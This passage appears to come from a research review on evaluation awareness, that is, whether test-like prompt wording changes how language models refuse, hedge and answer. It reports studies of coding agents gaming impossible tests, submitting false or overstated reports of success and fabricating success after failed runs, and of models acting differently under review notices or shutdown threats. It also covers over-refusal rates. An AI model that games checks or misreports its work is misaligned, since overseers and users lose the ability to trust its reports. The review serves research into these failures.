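The code scenario offers the fairest comparison of the five because both prompts asked for the same output. The model received a short faulty program in Python, JavaScript, Java or Go and had to return a repaired version in one marked block, with nothing outside it.

At Medium, all 19 replies to the test-like prompt had the right format, compared with 18 for the production-like prompt. At High, all 19 did again, compared with 14 for the production-like prompt, because the model more often added an explanation outside the block when the wording was casual. The test-like prompt did not improve the repairs themselves, with seven passing the pattern checks for each prompt at Medium and eight for each at High. At High, the test-like prompt therefore had five more well-formatted replies but only one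 more that passed both the format and pattern checks (8 against 7).

An unchanged pattern score is weak evidence that code quality stayed the same. The patterns match text such as a particular import or setting, so a working repair written another way would fail and a broken program containing the expected text would pass. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that running the programs against tests would be a much better check.

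They also report a refusal rate of 0.11 for test-like prompts and zero for production-like ones. The 0.11 represents two of 19 replies, and these may not be refusals. Every reply to the test-like prompt consisted only of a block of code, so none contained an ordinary refusal in prose. The word list would count a reply as a refusal if it had a code comment about unsafe input. Reading the two replies would show whether that happened.

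The format also makes hedging nearly impossible, because a reply can include a hedge only in a code comment. Almost every failed repair will therefore count as a confident error, whatever the framing. Based on the pattern checks, there are up to 12 such errors in 19 replies at Medium and up to 11 at High.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the improved format and unchanged repairs as specification gaming, meaning that a model follows the literal wording of a request but misses its purpose. Their Spec-Gaming Score is the share of replies that fail the combined check, so an honest but mistaken repair raises it as much as a deliberate trick. At High, the score was lower for the test-like prompt (0.58 against 0.63), the reverse of what their interpretation suggests.

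### Citations

In the citation scenario, the model was asked for DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to papers. Under the test-like prompt, it had to give exactly three different DOIs, numbered, without hedging and without sources such as Wikipedia. Under the production-like prompt, it was supposed to give up to three if it was certain and otherwise admit uncertainty.

The production-like prompt allowed the model to abstain, and about 75% of its replies to that prompt gave no DOI and expressed uncertainty. Because abstaining was allowed, all 20 replies in each cell counted as correct. With the test-like prompt, only 7 of 20 replies at Medium and 5 of 20 at High were correct. The accuracy gaps of 0.65 and 0.75 come from different rules for what counts as correct, not from a difference in how well the model knows the literature.

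In Ahmed and colleagues' data, the model probably abstained in most replies to both prompts, even though the test-like prompt required three DOIs and forbade hedging. It gave no DOI in 65% of replies to the test-like prompt at Medium and 75% at High, and exactly three DOIs in all the rest. The share of replies with uncertain language was also 65% and 75%, so these were probably the same replies. The researchers instead describe the replies to the test-like prompt as hedged attempts at citation, in contrast to the avoidance they saw with the other prompt.

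This is sensible behaviour for a model with no access to a library catalogue. The researchers checked only whether a string looked like a DOI, so we don't know whether the DOIs in the remaining replies existed or belonged to relevant papers. A reply with three invented DOIs and no warning would be a clear confident error, but it would count as a success in the study.

### An index of evaluation awareness

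Ahmed and colleagues combine three of their measures into an Evaluation Awareness Index. For each scenario and reasoning setting, they take the difference between the test-like and production-like prompts in reasoning length, hedging rate and answer-only compliance. They then compute

EAI = ⅓ × [z(change in length) + z(change in hedging) − z(change in answer-only compliance)]

where z(x) is x minus the average change across all the comparisons, divided by the standard deviation of those changes. The index is high when a test-like prompt brings longer reasoning, more hedges and fewer bare answers than it does in the other comparisons.

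The index can rank scenarios against each other, but it can't show whether there is an effect, because its scores are standardised and always average zero over the whole set. If every effect doubled, every score would stay the same, and if the effects were pure noise, some comparisons would still score high.

Ahmed and colleagues give the formula for the index but report no values. Their tables include all three components for the four comparisons with the review notice and the Urdu headers. Standardised over these four, the index for the review notice is −0.44 at Medium and 0.79 at High, and for the Urdu headers it is −0.27 at Medium and −0.08 at High. The review notice at Medium has the lowest score despite the largest increase in reasoning (1,296 characters), because only one reply stopped being answer-only and the single hedge appeared in the production-like condition. With so few hedges,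 a change in one or two replies can change the index substantially.

A more serious objection is that a model could score high without recognising a test, just by following instructions. When a prompt asked for steps, such a model would write more and give fewer bare numbers, and both changes raise the index.

### What a request for steps does by itself

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, varied the output they requested without suggesting that the models were being tested. They gave 29 open models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and a set of logic and language tasks. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and another for only the final answer. In a third condition, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens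 (a token is a word or part of one), which left no room to reason.

Many models did not give a bare answer when asked for one. On each of the two mathematics sets, an average of 43% of replies ran past 16 tokens, and on GSM8K the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", about a third of the GSM8K replies were long. Whether a model gives only the answer evidently depends heavily on the model and the exact wording of the prompt, so a fall of 0.4 in one model, after a change from "answer only" to a request for steps, needs no special explanation.

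Writing out the steps also improved the answers. On the MATH-500 questions where models gave a long reply despite the instruction, 38.0% of those replies were right, compared with 17.7% of the cut-off answers and 46.9% of the step-by-step ones. When the researchers reworded the one sentence that asked for the final answer, accuracy rose with the share of long replies in every model where that share changed substantially. If a test-like prompt also asks for steps, a small gain in accuracy could therefore come entirely from the steps.

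GPT-OSS-20B gained so little because it reasons before answering even when the prompt asks for only a number. Ariel and colleagues saw something similar in the commercial model Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. It often wrote out its working even when they asked for only the answer, and asking for steps raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by just 2.7 points, compared with 16.0 points over the cut-off answers.

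The request for steps can explain the longer reasoning, the loss of bare answers and most of the pattern in accuracy. It explains the code repair result less well, because both prompts asked for the same output but the exam-style wording produced better formatting at High. That difference of five replies is the study's best sign that test-like wording has its own effect, though it may only show that formal wording draws attention to the format.

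A cleaner experiment would resemble Burnat and Davidson's on safety prompts. They kept the surrounding text the same and changed only the clause that framed the task as an evaluation, a live user's request or a standalone request. They also worded each task in two ways and sampled seven replies to each version, so the effect of framing can be compared with the effects of rewording and chance. From their pilot, they estimate that a study would need 103 items to reliably detect the difference in refusals between the evaluation and standalone framings, and 884 to detect the smaller difference between the evaluation and live-user framings. In arithmetic, where refusals and hedges are rare, 24 replies per cell are far too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

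### Other notices on harmless tasks

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, kept the task the same and varied a notice about observation. Four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether artificial intelligence has consciousness, in 100 debates of ten rounds each. With a notice that people would monitor and evaluate the debate, vocabulary variety rose by about 24–25% between the first and last rounds. It rose by 22.2% with an automated auditor and 17.7% with a human audience that was not monitoring. Messages were longest with this audience.

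Requests for steps or bare answers can't explain these differences. But vocabulary was measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so the longer messages may explain part of the smaller rise. Some of the notices also included a statement that evaluators would judge how the models represented their own nature, which was close to the subject of the debate. The results concern only style, because a debate about consciousness has no answer key.

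*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding tasks that have no honest solution. It alters the automatic tests of ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a function that should return 2 might have a test that requires 3. Models were instructed to prioritize the description and not to change the tests, so any model that passed must have taken a shortcut. The right response is to report the contradiction, so the benchmark tests whether a model will abstain when it should.

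*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that telling one Claude model that its work would be reviewed or recorded made it falsely pass far fewer such tasks, without harming its ordinary work. The models tested admitted their shortcuts when asked for a report, but mostly didn't otherwise. Hardly any of the transcripts mentioned being tested, though they left out the hidden reasoning. The result shows that a notice can matter in harmless coding, but not that the model believed it was in a test, since a conscientious programmer might also take more care before a review.

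Access to the tests also changes what coding agents build. *Building to the Test* (2026) compared agents with and without access to the tests during otherwise identical tasks. Agents without access built too little of the software library they had been asked for, while those with access passed the tests by putting the tested behaviour in a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. This isn't evidence that framing a task as a test through a label or layout has an effect, because the tests specify exactly what to build.

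### Permission to stop

In *ImpossibleBench*, the wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models passed impossible versions of small programming problems. With two loosely worded prompts, GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, each passed more than 85% of one set of these tasks. With a stricter prompt, which included an instruction to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The wording had no significant effect on performance on the original, solvable versions.

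The strict wording had less effect on larger tasks from real software projects, where it lowered GPT-5's pass rate on the impossible versions only from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models a way to flag a task for a human and end the session, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. As in the citation scenario, a permitted way to decline can make a large difference, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

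*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested code models with instructions to answer only when more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", which would carry no penalty. The models still tended to write code. In the published example, the task was to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, but the model OpenCoder wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares.

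The two results are compatible if the models in the second study didn't detect a problem. A model can find a contradiction between a test and a description by comparing the files, but if it misreads "difference" as "sum", the task still looks simple and nothing prompts it to abstain. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used very different models and the second gives an example and a general description of the pattern but no abstention rate.

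With suitable training, models can learn to abstain on coding tasks they would probably fail. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a model that learned to abstain often. To test whether it chose well, the researchers made it attempt every task. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it failed 99% of the tasks on which it would have abstained, compared with 85% of all tasks. On an easier mixture of tasks, the figures were 86% and 58%. The second result is better evidence that the model chose well, because on LiveCodeBench even random abstentions would mostly fall on tasks it fails.

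### Claims of success in coding

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often coding agents submit repairs that don't solve the problem. Four models each tried to fix 50 real software bugs, with five attempts per bug. In the table, coverage is the share of runs in which the agent submitted a repair, and selective risk is the share of submitted repairs that failed the project's tests.

| Model | Coverage | Bugs fixed, share of all runs | Selective risk |
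|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 29% |

GPT-5 submitted a repair on every attempt, and all five of its repairs were wrong for 19 of the 50 bugs. The five wrong repairs to a bug were usually similar, which suggests that the agent had misread the problem in the same way each time. Asking it to state its understanding of the bug before editing raised the success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

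Gemini has the lowest selective risk, and Mehta describes its failures as honest because it often submitted nothing. But on all five bugs where Gemini submitted no repair, it was repeating the same commands, and on four it came close to the 250-step limit. It probably got stuck and ran out of steps rather than deciding to abstain, though submitting nothing is still safer for the user than submitting a wrong repair.

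Mehta also gave the agents bug reports for bugs he had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents changed it in 60% to 90% of runs, with GPT-5 doing best. Obedience may again explain part of this, because a bug report is a request for a change and nothing in the prompt indicated that the bug was already fixed.

When a coding agent submits a repair, it implies that the repair works, even if it doesn't say so. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that agents gave developers in real sessions and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that the missing database tables existed. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code had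 discarded every command that created a table.

The 37% figure is a share of reports, each of which can contain many claims, and it includes reports with statements that the agent hadn't established but may have been true. In a separate collection of 339 disputed claims, 69% overstated the success of the task. This share is probably higher than in agents' reports generally, because the collection includes only claims that a user challenged and the agent withdrew, and users are more likely to notice that a program doesn't work than that an agent has misdescribed a log file.

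Agents often don't disclose problems when their work fails. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents working on a command line fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, usually starting when the run could no longer recover. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) had agents build on their own code over many steps. Two Claude models mentioned a shortcoming in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. The agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, so many of the reports that left out a shortcoming may be sincere mistakes rather than attempts to hide a failure.

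The reports that Yang and colleagues sampled come from real use, so confident errors in coding also occur outside benchmarks. Whether they are more or less common in real use is unknown, because none of these studies gave the same agent the same coding task both as a test and as ordinary work and then compared its reports.

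## Is the belief in a test the cause, or the wording and answer format?

A model might hedge more on an arithmetic question when the prompt includes an exam header and an instruction to show working, for any of three reasons. It may have inferred that it is being tested and become more careful. It may be reacting to the header itself, because text under such headers in its training data was cautious. Or the instruction to show working may just leave more room for words like "probably". The prompts that Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B can't separate these explanations, because most of the test-like versions also required a different kind of answer.

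The explanations make different predictions.

| If the cause is | Behaviour should change when | Behaviour should stay the same when |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a test | The model recognises a test, whatever the layout | Only the layout changes |
| Surface features | The prompt looks like a benchmark item, even in real use | A test has the wording of an ordinary message |
| Bundled instructions | The prompt asks for steps, brevity or a definite answer, with or without a test | The prompt mentions a test but asks for the same kind of answer |

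To separate them, researchers could write each task in eight versions, combining an exam or chat layout, a test or real context, and the presence or absence of the extra instruction. The unusual combinations do occur, as when a student makes a real request by pasting in a multiple-choice homework question, or a researcher words a test like an ordinary message. This design would show the effect of the context, but not of the model's belief about it. To measure the effect of belief, researchers would also have to change whether the model recognises the test while keeping the prompt the same, for example by editing its reasoning or internal activity. Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, but several studies have run parts of it.

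### Do models recognise tests, or only their format?

Nayan and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use, not whether the models refused. They used Devbunova's dataset of 5,733 prompts, in which the format (benchmark or casual) and the context (test or real use) vary separately. On ordinary conversations, where format and context usually go together, the best of their 37 models had an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622, and most of the results they list are close to chance.

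Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's score fell from 0.676 on the ordinary conversations to 0.508 on the crossed prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models called nearly everything in benchmark format a test, so they were right about more than 90% of the tests in that format but almost none of the real requests.

Even the 0.622 is doubtful evidence of recognition. It came from Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest models in the study, and models of that size were near chance on ordinary conversations. A model's rank on the ordinary conversations also did not reliably predict its rank on the crossed prompts (rank correlation −0.18, not significant). This affects how to read the study's earlier result that the models best at spotting tests were the least affected by reworded harmful requests. Those models may have been the best at spotting benchmark formatting rather than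 tests.

The drop may partly reflect a lack of evidence in the prompts rather than a weakness in the models. If a researcher words a test exactly like an ordinary message, the prompt may contain nothing that identifies it as a test, and no reader could do well. Testing people on the same prompts would show how much of the drop comes from this lack of evidence.

The models' internal activity may carry a little more information than their answers. On the crossed prompts, probes of ten Gemma models reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer (a layer is one stage of the model's computation). But picking the best of many layers inflates these scores, and the averages across layers were only 0.46 to 0.60.

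### Human labels, added notices and single clauses

The largest study to compare these causes for refusal, *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), covers about 32,000 replies. It is a draft technical report by a single researcher and has had little outside scrutiny. Jonnalagadda summarised it for the forum LessWrong in *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*. The forum page carries an automated rejection notice under a rule against text that language models wrote or edited. The summary gives about 18,000 replies for the last of the three stages, while the report gives 4,970. However, Jonnalagadda filed the plans for the last two stages before running them, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

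The notice in this study tells the model that this is an evaluation, that safety researchers will review the response, and that the response will be compared with deployment behaviour. In the first stage, eight models answered 125 questions from each of four sets (general knowledge, school mathematics, safety and common misconceptions), with and without the notice. None of the 32 combinations of model and question set showed a significant change in refusal. In mathematics, refusals were near zero with or without the notice, so there were almost no refusals for it to change.

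The notice did change one result on a harmless task. Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, scored 19.0 percentage points higher on the knowledge questions with the notice. Jonnalagadda suggests that the model may try harder in an evaluation, or that the notice may make the prompts more like benchmark questions it saw in training. Qwen3's reasoning mentioned a test in 24% of its knowledge replies with the notice and in none with a neutral prompt. In mathematics, the figure rose only from zero to 3.2%.

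The second stage drew on 976 prompts that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had released, each labelled as test or deployment. Jonnalagadda took 100 of each kind and gave them to six models. The third stage tested the notice and its separate clauses on prompts from alignment tests, which assess a model's values and conduct rather than its skills. The table gives changes in refusal in percentage points.

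| Model | Test-labelled prompts compared with deployment-labelled ones | Full notice, on alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +13.0 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +12.5 | +5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +11.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +9.5 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +9.0 | +5.0 |
| Kimi K2 | +7.5 | +3.0 |

The label had a significant effect on every model except Kimi K2, after correction for multiple comparisons. The notice had a significant effect only on Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3, and in opposite directions. When Jonnagaladda averaged over all 200 prompts in the second stage, the notice changed no model's refusal rate by more than 1.5 points.

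The labelled prompts don't establish that models respond to something test-like, because the labels weren't assigned at random and the two groups of prompts ask for different things. About half of the test-labelled prompts came from alignment tests, which often ask for something a model ought to refuse, while the deployment prompts were mostly everyday requests. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 18% of the test-labelled prompts and 2% of the deployment prompts, and a difference in harmfulness could easily account for that gap. Jonnalagadda describes the result as predictive, not causal. The obvious next step is to measure refusal on prompts like Devbunova's, which vary format and context separately.

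The clause experiment was meant to show which part of the notice matters. Claude's lower refusal rate might come from the clause about deployment behaviour, if the model took it as a hint to answer as it normally would. Jonnalagadda tried each clause alone on six models. None of the 18 effects was statistically significant after correction, and none was larger than 4 points in either direction. The three separate effects add up to −7.7 points for Claude, close to the −6.7 for the full notice, and to +5.1 for Qwen3, close to +5.4. These sums are consistent with every clause contributing a little, but also with other explanations, because the uncertainty in each comparison (roughly 6 or 7 points either way) is about as large as the full notice's effect.

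On its own, the clause "this is an evaluation" made Qwen3's reasoning mention a test about 13 times as often as the neutral prompt did, but it barely changed the refusal rate. If Qwen3 refused because it recognised a test, that clause should have produced most of the effect on refusals.

Jonnalagadda also tested this link directly on safety questions. If mentioning a test leads to refusal, the notice should raise refusal most on the questions where it makes Qwen3 start mentioning a test. In the first sample, refusal rose 22.2 points more on those questions than on questions where Qwen3 mentioned no test with or without the notice. In a planned repeat with 200 new questions, the difference was −1.7 points. The original result therefore looks like a fluke, although the repeat's 95% confidence interval (−17.5 to +13.9) leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction.

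In that repeat, refusal rose by 21.7 points even on questions where Qwen3 never mentioned a test. On the 65 such questions for Claude Opus 4.7, refusal fell by 33.9 points. That fall is hard to trust because, in the first stage, the same notice produced no change in Claude's average refusal on 125 safety questions, with an interval of about −10 to +13 points. Until someone explains the conflict, the later estimate of −6.7 points is a better guide.

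### Thoughts about ability and thoughts about limits

Zhuang and Aranguri seem to offer stronger evidence that the belief is the cause. When Qwen3-32B's reasoning treated a harmful request as a test of what it can do, the model complied 57.3% of the time, compared with 25.2% when its reasoning treated the request as a test of what it will or won't do, a gap of 32.1 points. They repeated the comparison while steering the model (adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity). The gap was 45.5 points when they steered towards awareness of tests and 23.6 points when they steered away from it.

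These gaps of 24 to 46 points are only correlations. A request with elaborate formatting rules tends to prompt the thought that the model's ability to follow instructions is being tested, while a plainly dangerous request tends to prompt both thoughts about limits and a refusal. The rule for sorting the remarks may also create part of the gap, because it counts "testing if I can bypass restrictions" as a remark about ability, and a model that describes the task that way may already be inclined to comply.

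In the paper's tables, the size of the gap depends heavily on the mix of prompts. With all replies pooled, refusal was 37 points higher after remarks about limits than after remarks about ability. When each prompt counts equally, the difference is 25 points. On one prompt, a request for a bomb-making guide, the model complied in 113 of 178 replies with a remark about ability (63%), 44 of 74 with a remark about limits (59%), and 81% of those that didn't mention a test. One prompt is weak evidence, but the large average gap clearly doesn't hold for every prompt.

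Inserting a thought into the model's reasoning tests cause better than a correlation does. The 21.9-point gap reported earlier involved a thought that mentioned refusing, but the same experiment included a fairer pair of thoughts that differed by one word. In one, the user might be testing the model "for capabilities", and in the other, "for safety". Refusal was 55.9% with "capabilities" and 61.7% with "safety", a gap of 5.8 points (interval 2.5 to 9.5). The effect is real, but it is less than a fifth of the 32-point correlation.

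Cutting a remark that the model wrote itself had even less effect. Zhuang and Aranguri took replies to 44 prompts and let the model continue either from just before its remark about a test or from just after it. Pooling their counts gives the following refusal rates:

| Kind of remark | Remark cut | Remark kept |
|---|---|---|
| About ability | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| About limits | 73.5% | 74.6% |

The remark therefore changed refusal by about one point at most. But in 66% of the continuations without the remark, the model wrote another of the same kind, more than half the time in the very next sentence, so Zhuang and Aranguri draw no causal conclusion. The result suggests that the prompt and the earlier reasoning had already determined how the model would interpret the request, and that the remark mostly stated that interpretation.

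Other models may differ. Zhuang and Aranguri note that earlier work by Aranguri and Bloom found that the sentence itself did change compliance in Kimi K2.5. But Jonnalagadda reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found almost no effect from adding such sentences to the reasoning of eight open models, and a small effect from removing them. Feng and colleagues also found that such remarks played a small role.

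A model could recognise a test without writing about it, and editing its reasoning would miss that. To try to change the recognition directly, Nayan and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separates test prompts from deployment prompts. They then shifted the activity along that direction at three layers while the model answered 200 harmful requests. Shifting towards "deployment" lowered compliance by about 7.5 points, and shifting towards "evaluation" raised it by the same amount. Random directions had no such effect.

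This is the closest any evidence here comes to changing a belief without changing the prompt. If the direction represents belief in a test, that belief made this model less careful, which is the opposite of the effect that the safety notices used by Garg and colleagues had on other models. The notices would then have to work through something else, such as the mention of safety. However, the direction may also represent benchmark formatting or a general sense that nothing is at stake. There is good evidence that internal states affect refusal, but much weaker evidence that this state is a belief about being tested.

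### Instructions to give an answer

Instructions have a more obvious effect, especially on abstention. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, scored 67,221 replies from 11 models on 291 tasks where the right response is often to hold back. In 133 of the tasks the model had to recognise which questions had no answer, in 33 it had to notice an ambiguity and ask for clarification, and in 125 it had to find errors in a draft solution.

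Kumar studied the effect of threats, such as a message that the model would soon be shut down. Some versions of the prompt also had a line demanding compliance. For multiple-choice questions, this line told the model to answer every one with a letter and not to refuse or claim that information was missing. Another version paired the line with a harmless message about a quality audit instead of a threat. The table shows the change in overall accuracy from a plain prompt, in percentage points, for five of the models.

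| Model | Line with a harmless message | Line with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −26.9 | −16.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −17.0 | −20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −15.8 | −11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −9.3 | −30.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.2 | −1.3 |

With the harmless message, the line lowered accuracy significantly in eight of the 11 models, though the drop in one of the eight, Gemma 3 27B, would not be significant under the stricter threshold that Kumar applied to the threats. The same eight models did worse with the line and a threat together. A threat without the line made almost no difference to any model.

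On the plain prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly declined every unanswerable question. With the threat and the line, it declined only 15.7% of them and picked a letter for the rest, while its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. Kumar read all 445 of the model's failures across the three kinds of task and found that every one was a wrong answer rather than a refusal or an empty reply. By the definition used here, a bare letter in reply to an unanswerable question is a confident error, so the prompt turned most of the model's correct abstentions into confident errors.

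The line alone does not account for that figure. With a harmless message, the line lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall accuracy by only 9.3 points, about a third of the drop with the threat. Kumar calls the line both necessary and sufficient for the collapse, which is fair for Gemini and GPT-5.4 but not for DeepSeek V4 Pro, where most of the drop required both the line and the threat. The comparison with the harmless message is also imperfect, because the plain prompt had no system message (the text a developer places before the user's own) and a quality audit is itself a mild hint of a review.

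Obedience seems a simpler description of the failures than Kumar's, which is a collapse of metacognition, the model's knowledge of what it knows. A model that must answer with a letter and must not report missing information has no permitted way to say a question is unanswerable. For the error-finding tasks, the line also contained the claim that the faulty solution was correct. The two Claude models mostly ignored these instructions, so obedience was not inevitable. But both asked for clarification significantly less often under the threat and the line, by 14.1 and 20.2 points, on a small set of tasks.

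Some older results fit this pattern. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on harmless classification tasks, often asking how a person of a given race, religion or gender would answer. Some prompts let the model reply freely, others asked for only the label, and the strictest also required it to pick one of the options. When rating how offensive a text was, models tended to refuse more if they could reply freely. Gemma-2-9B refused 39.65% of the free-reply prompts but only 13.18% of all prompts. The three kinds of prompt were about equally common, so nearly all its refusals must have come from the free-reply prompts.

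The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Llama-2-13B refused 74.29% of the free-reply prompts and 87.36% of all prompts, so it must have refused the stricter prompts more often. The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases like "I'm sorry" at the start of a reply, so they would have missed replies that gave a label and then objected to the question. In their overall analysis, the model and task mattered more than the wording of the prompt, and the newest Llama and Qwen models in the study hardly ever refused.

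Both tests and real products can require a model to answer. A multiple-choice benchmark may accept only a letter, and Kumar points out that a customer-service system may be instructed never to turn a customer away. A prompt can also encourage the model to abstain by offering a set phrase such as "I abstain". Even if the model doesn't notice that it is being tested, a benchmark that requires an answer will overstate how often a product that allows "I don't know" makes confident errors. The benchmark will understate the rate if only the product requires an answer.

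### A framing with no test in it

Framings that don't mention a test can have a very large effect on refusal, as Kanke (2026) shows in *DeflectBench*. This suggests that belief in a test isn't the main reason why framing affects refusal. Kanke asked four models for misleading replies to 80 claims, such as "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup", using one of three well-known fallacies: pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, attacking the speaker or changing the subject. Each request came in several framings, and two other models judged the 23,990 replies.

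DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 refused almost nothing in any framing. The table shows how often the other two models refused.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| A debate coach preparing examples for students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| A political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| A stated intention to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| A choice among the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |

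Coaching removed nearly all the refusals, a change of 33 to 37 points. Garg and colleagues found that a test notice had an average effect of at most 13.8 points, although their requests were much more harmful. The subject of the claim mattered less than the framing, since average refusal across all models and framings varied by only 11 points between the 80 claims.

Besides changing the stated purpose, the coaching prompt gives the model a role and asks for a different kind of output. The models did respond differently, naming the fallacy in at least 89% of their replies. Labeling an example "this is a whataboutism" makes it less useful to a manipulator and more useful to a student, so answering the coaching prompt is arguably correct.

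The effect of offering a choice among three fallacies is harder to explain this way, because that prompt gives no educational purpose yet lowered refusal almost as much as coaching did. Offering options may make the request look like an exercise. But Claude added disclaimers that undercut its own answer in 75.5% of its replies to this prompt, so much of its caution shifted from refusing to qualifying. Kanke did not have a human check the judges' labels, and the two judges agreed much less on these disclaimers than on outright refusals.

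These results also make test notices harder to interpret. A notice about a safety evaluation gives the model a reason for the request, as coaching and campaigning do, and that reason may change what a sensible reply looks like. To show that the test itself matters, researchers would need to compare the notice with one of similar length that gives a different reason for the request. The note about product improvement in the study by Garg and colleagues comes close, but it explains only why a company keeps the logs, not the reason for the request.

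## Does a hedge mark the answers that are wrong?

A prompt that makes a model hedge more helps the user only if the extra hedges fall mostly on wrong answers. In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic problems (number base conversions, remainders, dates and days of the week) under two prompts. One praised caution and rewarded hedging where the model was uncertain, and the other praised competence and rewarded short, confident answers.

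### Praise for caution

The table gives the published rates as counts out of 24 replies. The last column shows the possible range of confident errors, given these counts, if the model refused nothing. The low end is the number if every hedge was on a wrong answer, and the high end is the number if none was.

| Reasoning setting | Prompt praises | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Possible confident errors |
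|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Caution | 15 | 9 | 3 | 6–9 |
| Medium | Competence | 15 | 9 | 1 | 8–9 |
| High | Caution | 19 | 5 | 4 | 1–5 |
| High | Competence | 16 | 8 | 1 | 7–8 |

Ahmed and colleagues report four confident errors when the prompt praised caution and eight when it praised competence, but they don't say which reasoning setting these counts cover. The counts can only be for High, because the caution prompt must have produced at least six confident errors at Medium and at least seven across both settings, more than the four reported.

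If the counts do come from High, we can also work out which answers were hedged. With praise for caution, one of the four hedged answers was wrong, compared with four of the 20 unhedged ones, so a hedge was very little help in spotting wrong answers. With praise for competence, the model hedged one right answer and none of its eight wrong ones. Praise for caution therefore led to four fewer confident errors, three because the model got more answers right and one because it hedged a mistake.

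All of these differences could be due to chance. If both prompts were equally likely to produce confident errors, a split at least as uneven as 4 against 8 would occur about one time in three (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.32). Even the increase in hedging, from two replies to seven across both settings, has a p-value of about 0.16. The evidence for a gain in accuracy is no stronger. Praise for caution lengthened the hidden reasoning by almost the same amount at both settings (547 and 546 characters), but accuracy rose only at High.

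A user may not have seen the hedges. Every reply to the caution prompt counted as answer-only, which should mean that it contained only the answer, yet three or four replies in each cell also counted as hedged. Both can be true only if the two checks used different text. For example, the search for hedging words may also have covered the hidden reasoning, in which case the user saw 24 plain answers with no warning.

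Ahmed and colleagues summarise this scenario with an Incentive Sensitivity Index:

ISI = (confident-error rate with competence − confident-error rate with caution) + ½ × (hedging rate with caution − hedging rate with competence)

At High this gives (8/24 − 4/24) + ½ × (4/24 − 1/24), or about 0.23. The index counts a hedge on a wrong answer twice. If the model adds "probably" to one more wrong answer under the caution prompt, the index rises by 1/24 because there is one fewer confident error, and by another 1/48 because there is one more hedged reply. A hedge on a right answer also adds 1/48, although it misleads the reader. If the model had hedged all 24 replies to the caution prompt, the index would have risen to 0.81, even though the hedges would have carried no information about which answers were wrong. The index measures how strongly the wording affects the replies, but a high value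 is not evidence that users are better warned.

### Unprompted hedges on factual questions

Sadi and colleagues provide much better evidence on where hedges fall. They filed their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies, and their five open models gave 1,420 replies to 142 factual questions. Each question came in a full version and in one with a key detail missing. A question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, for instance, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt asked only for an accurate and concise answer, so the hedges were the models' own. (The request to be concise may have discouraged some.)

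Leaving out abstentions and requests for clarification, the published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 128 | 390 | 518 |
| Right answers | 72 | 579 | 651 |
| Share wrong | 64.0% | 40.2% | 44.3% |

The models hedged more often when they were wrong, but most of their wrong answers had no hedge. They hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a difference well beyond chance. After allowing for each question's difficulty and for differences between models, the odds of a hedge were about 2.5 times as high on a wrong answer as on a right one.

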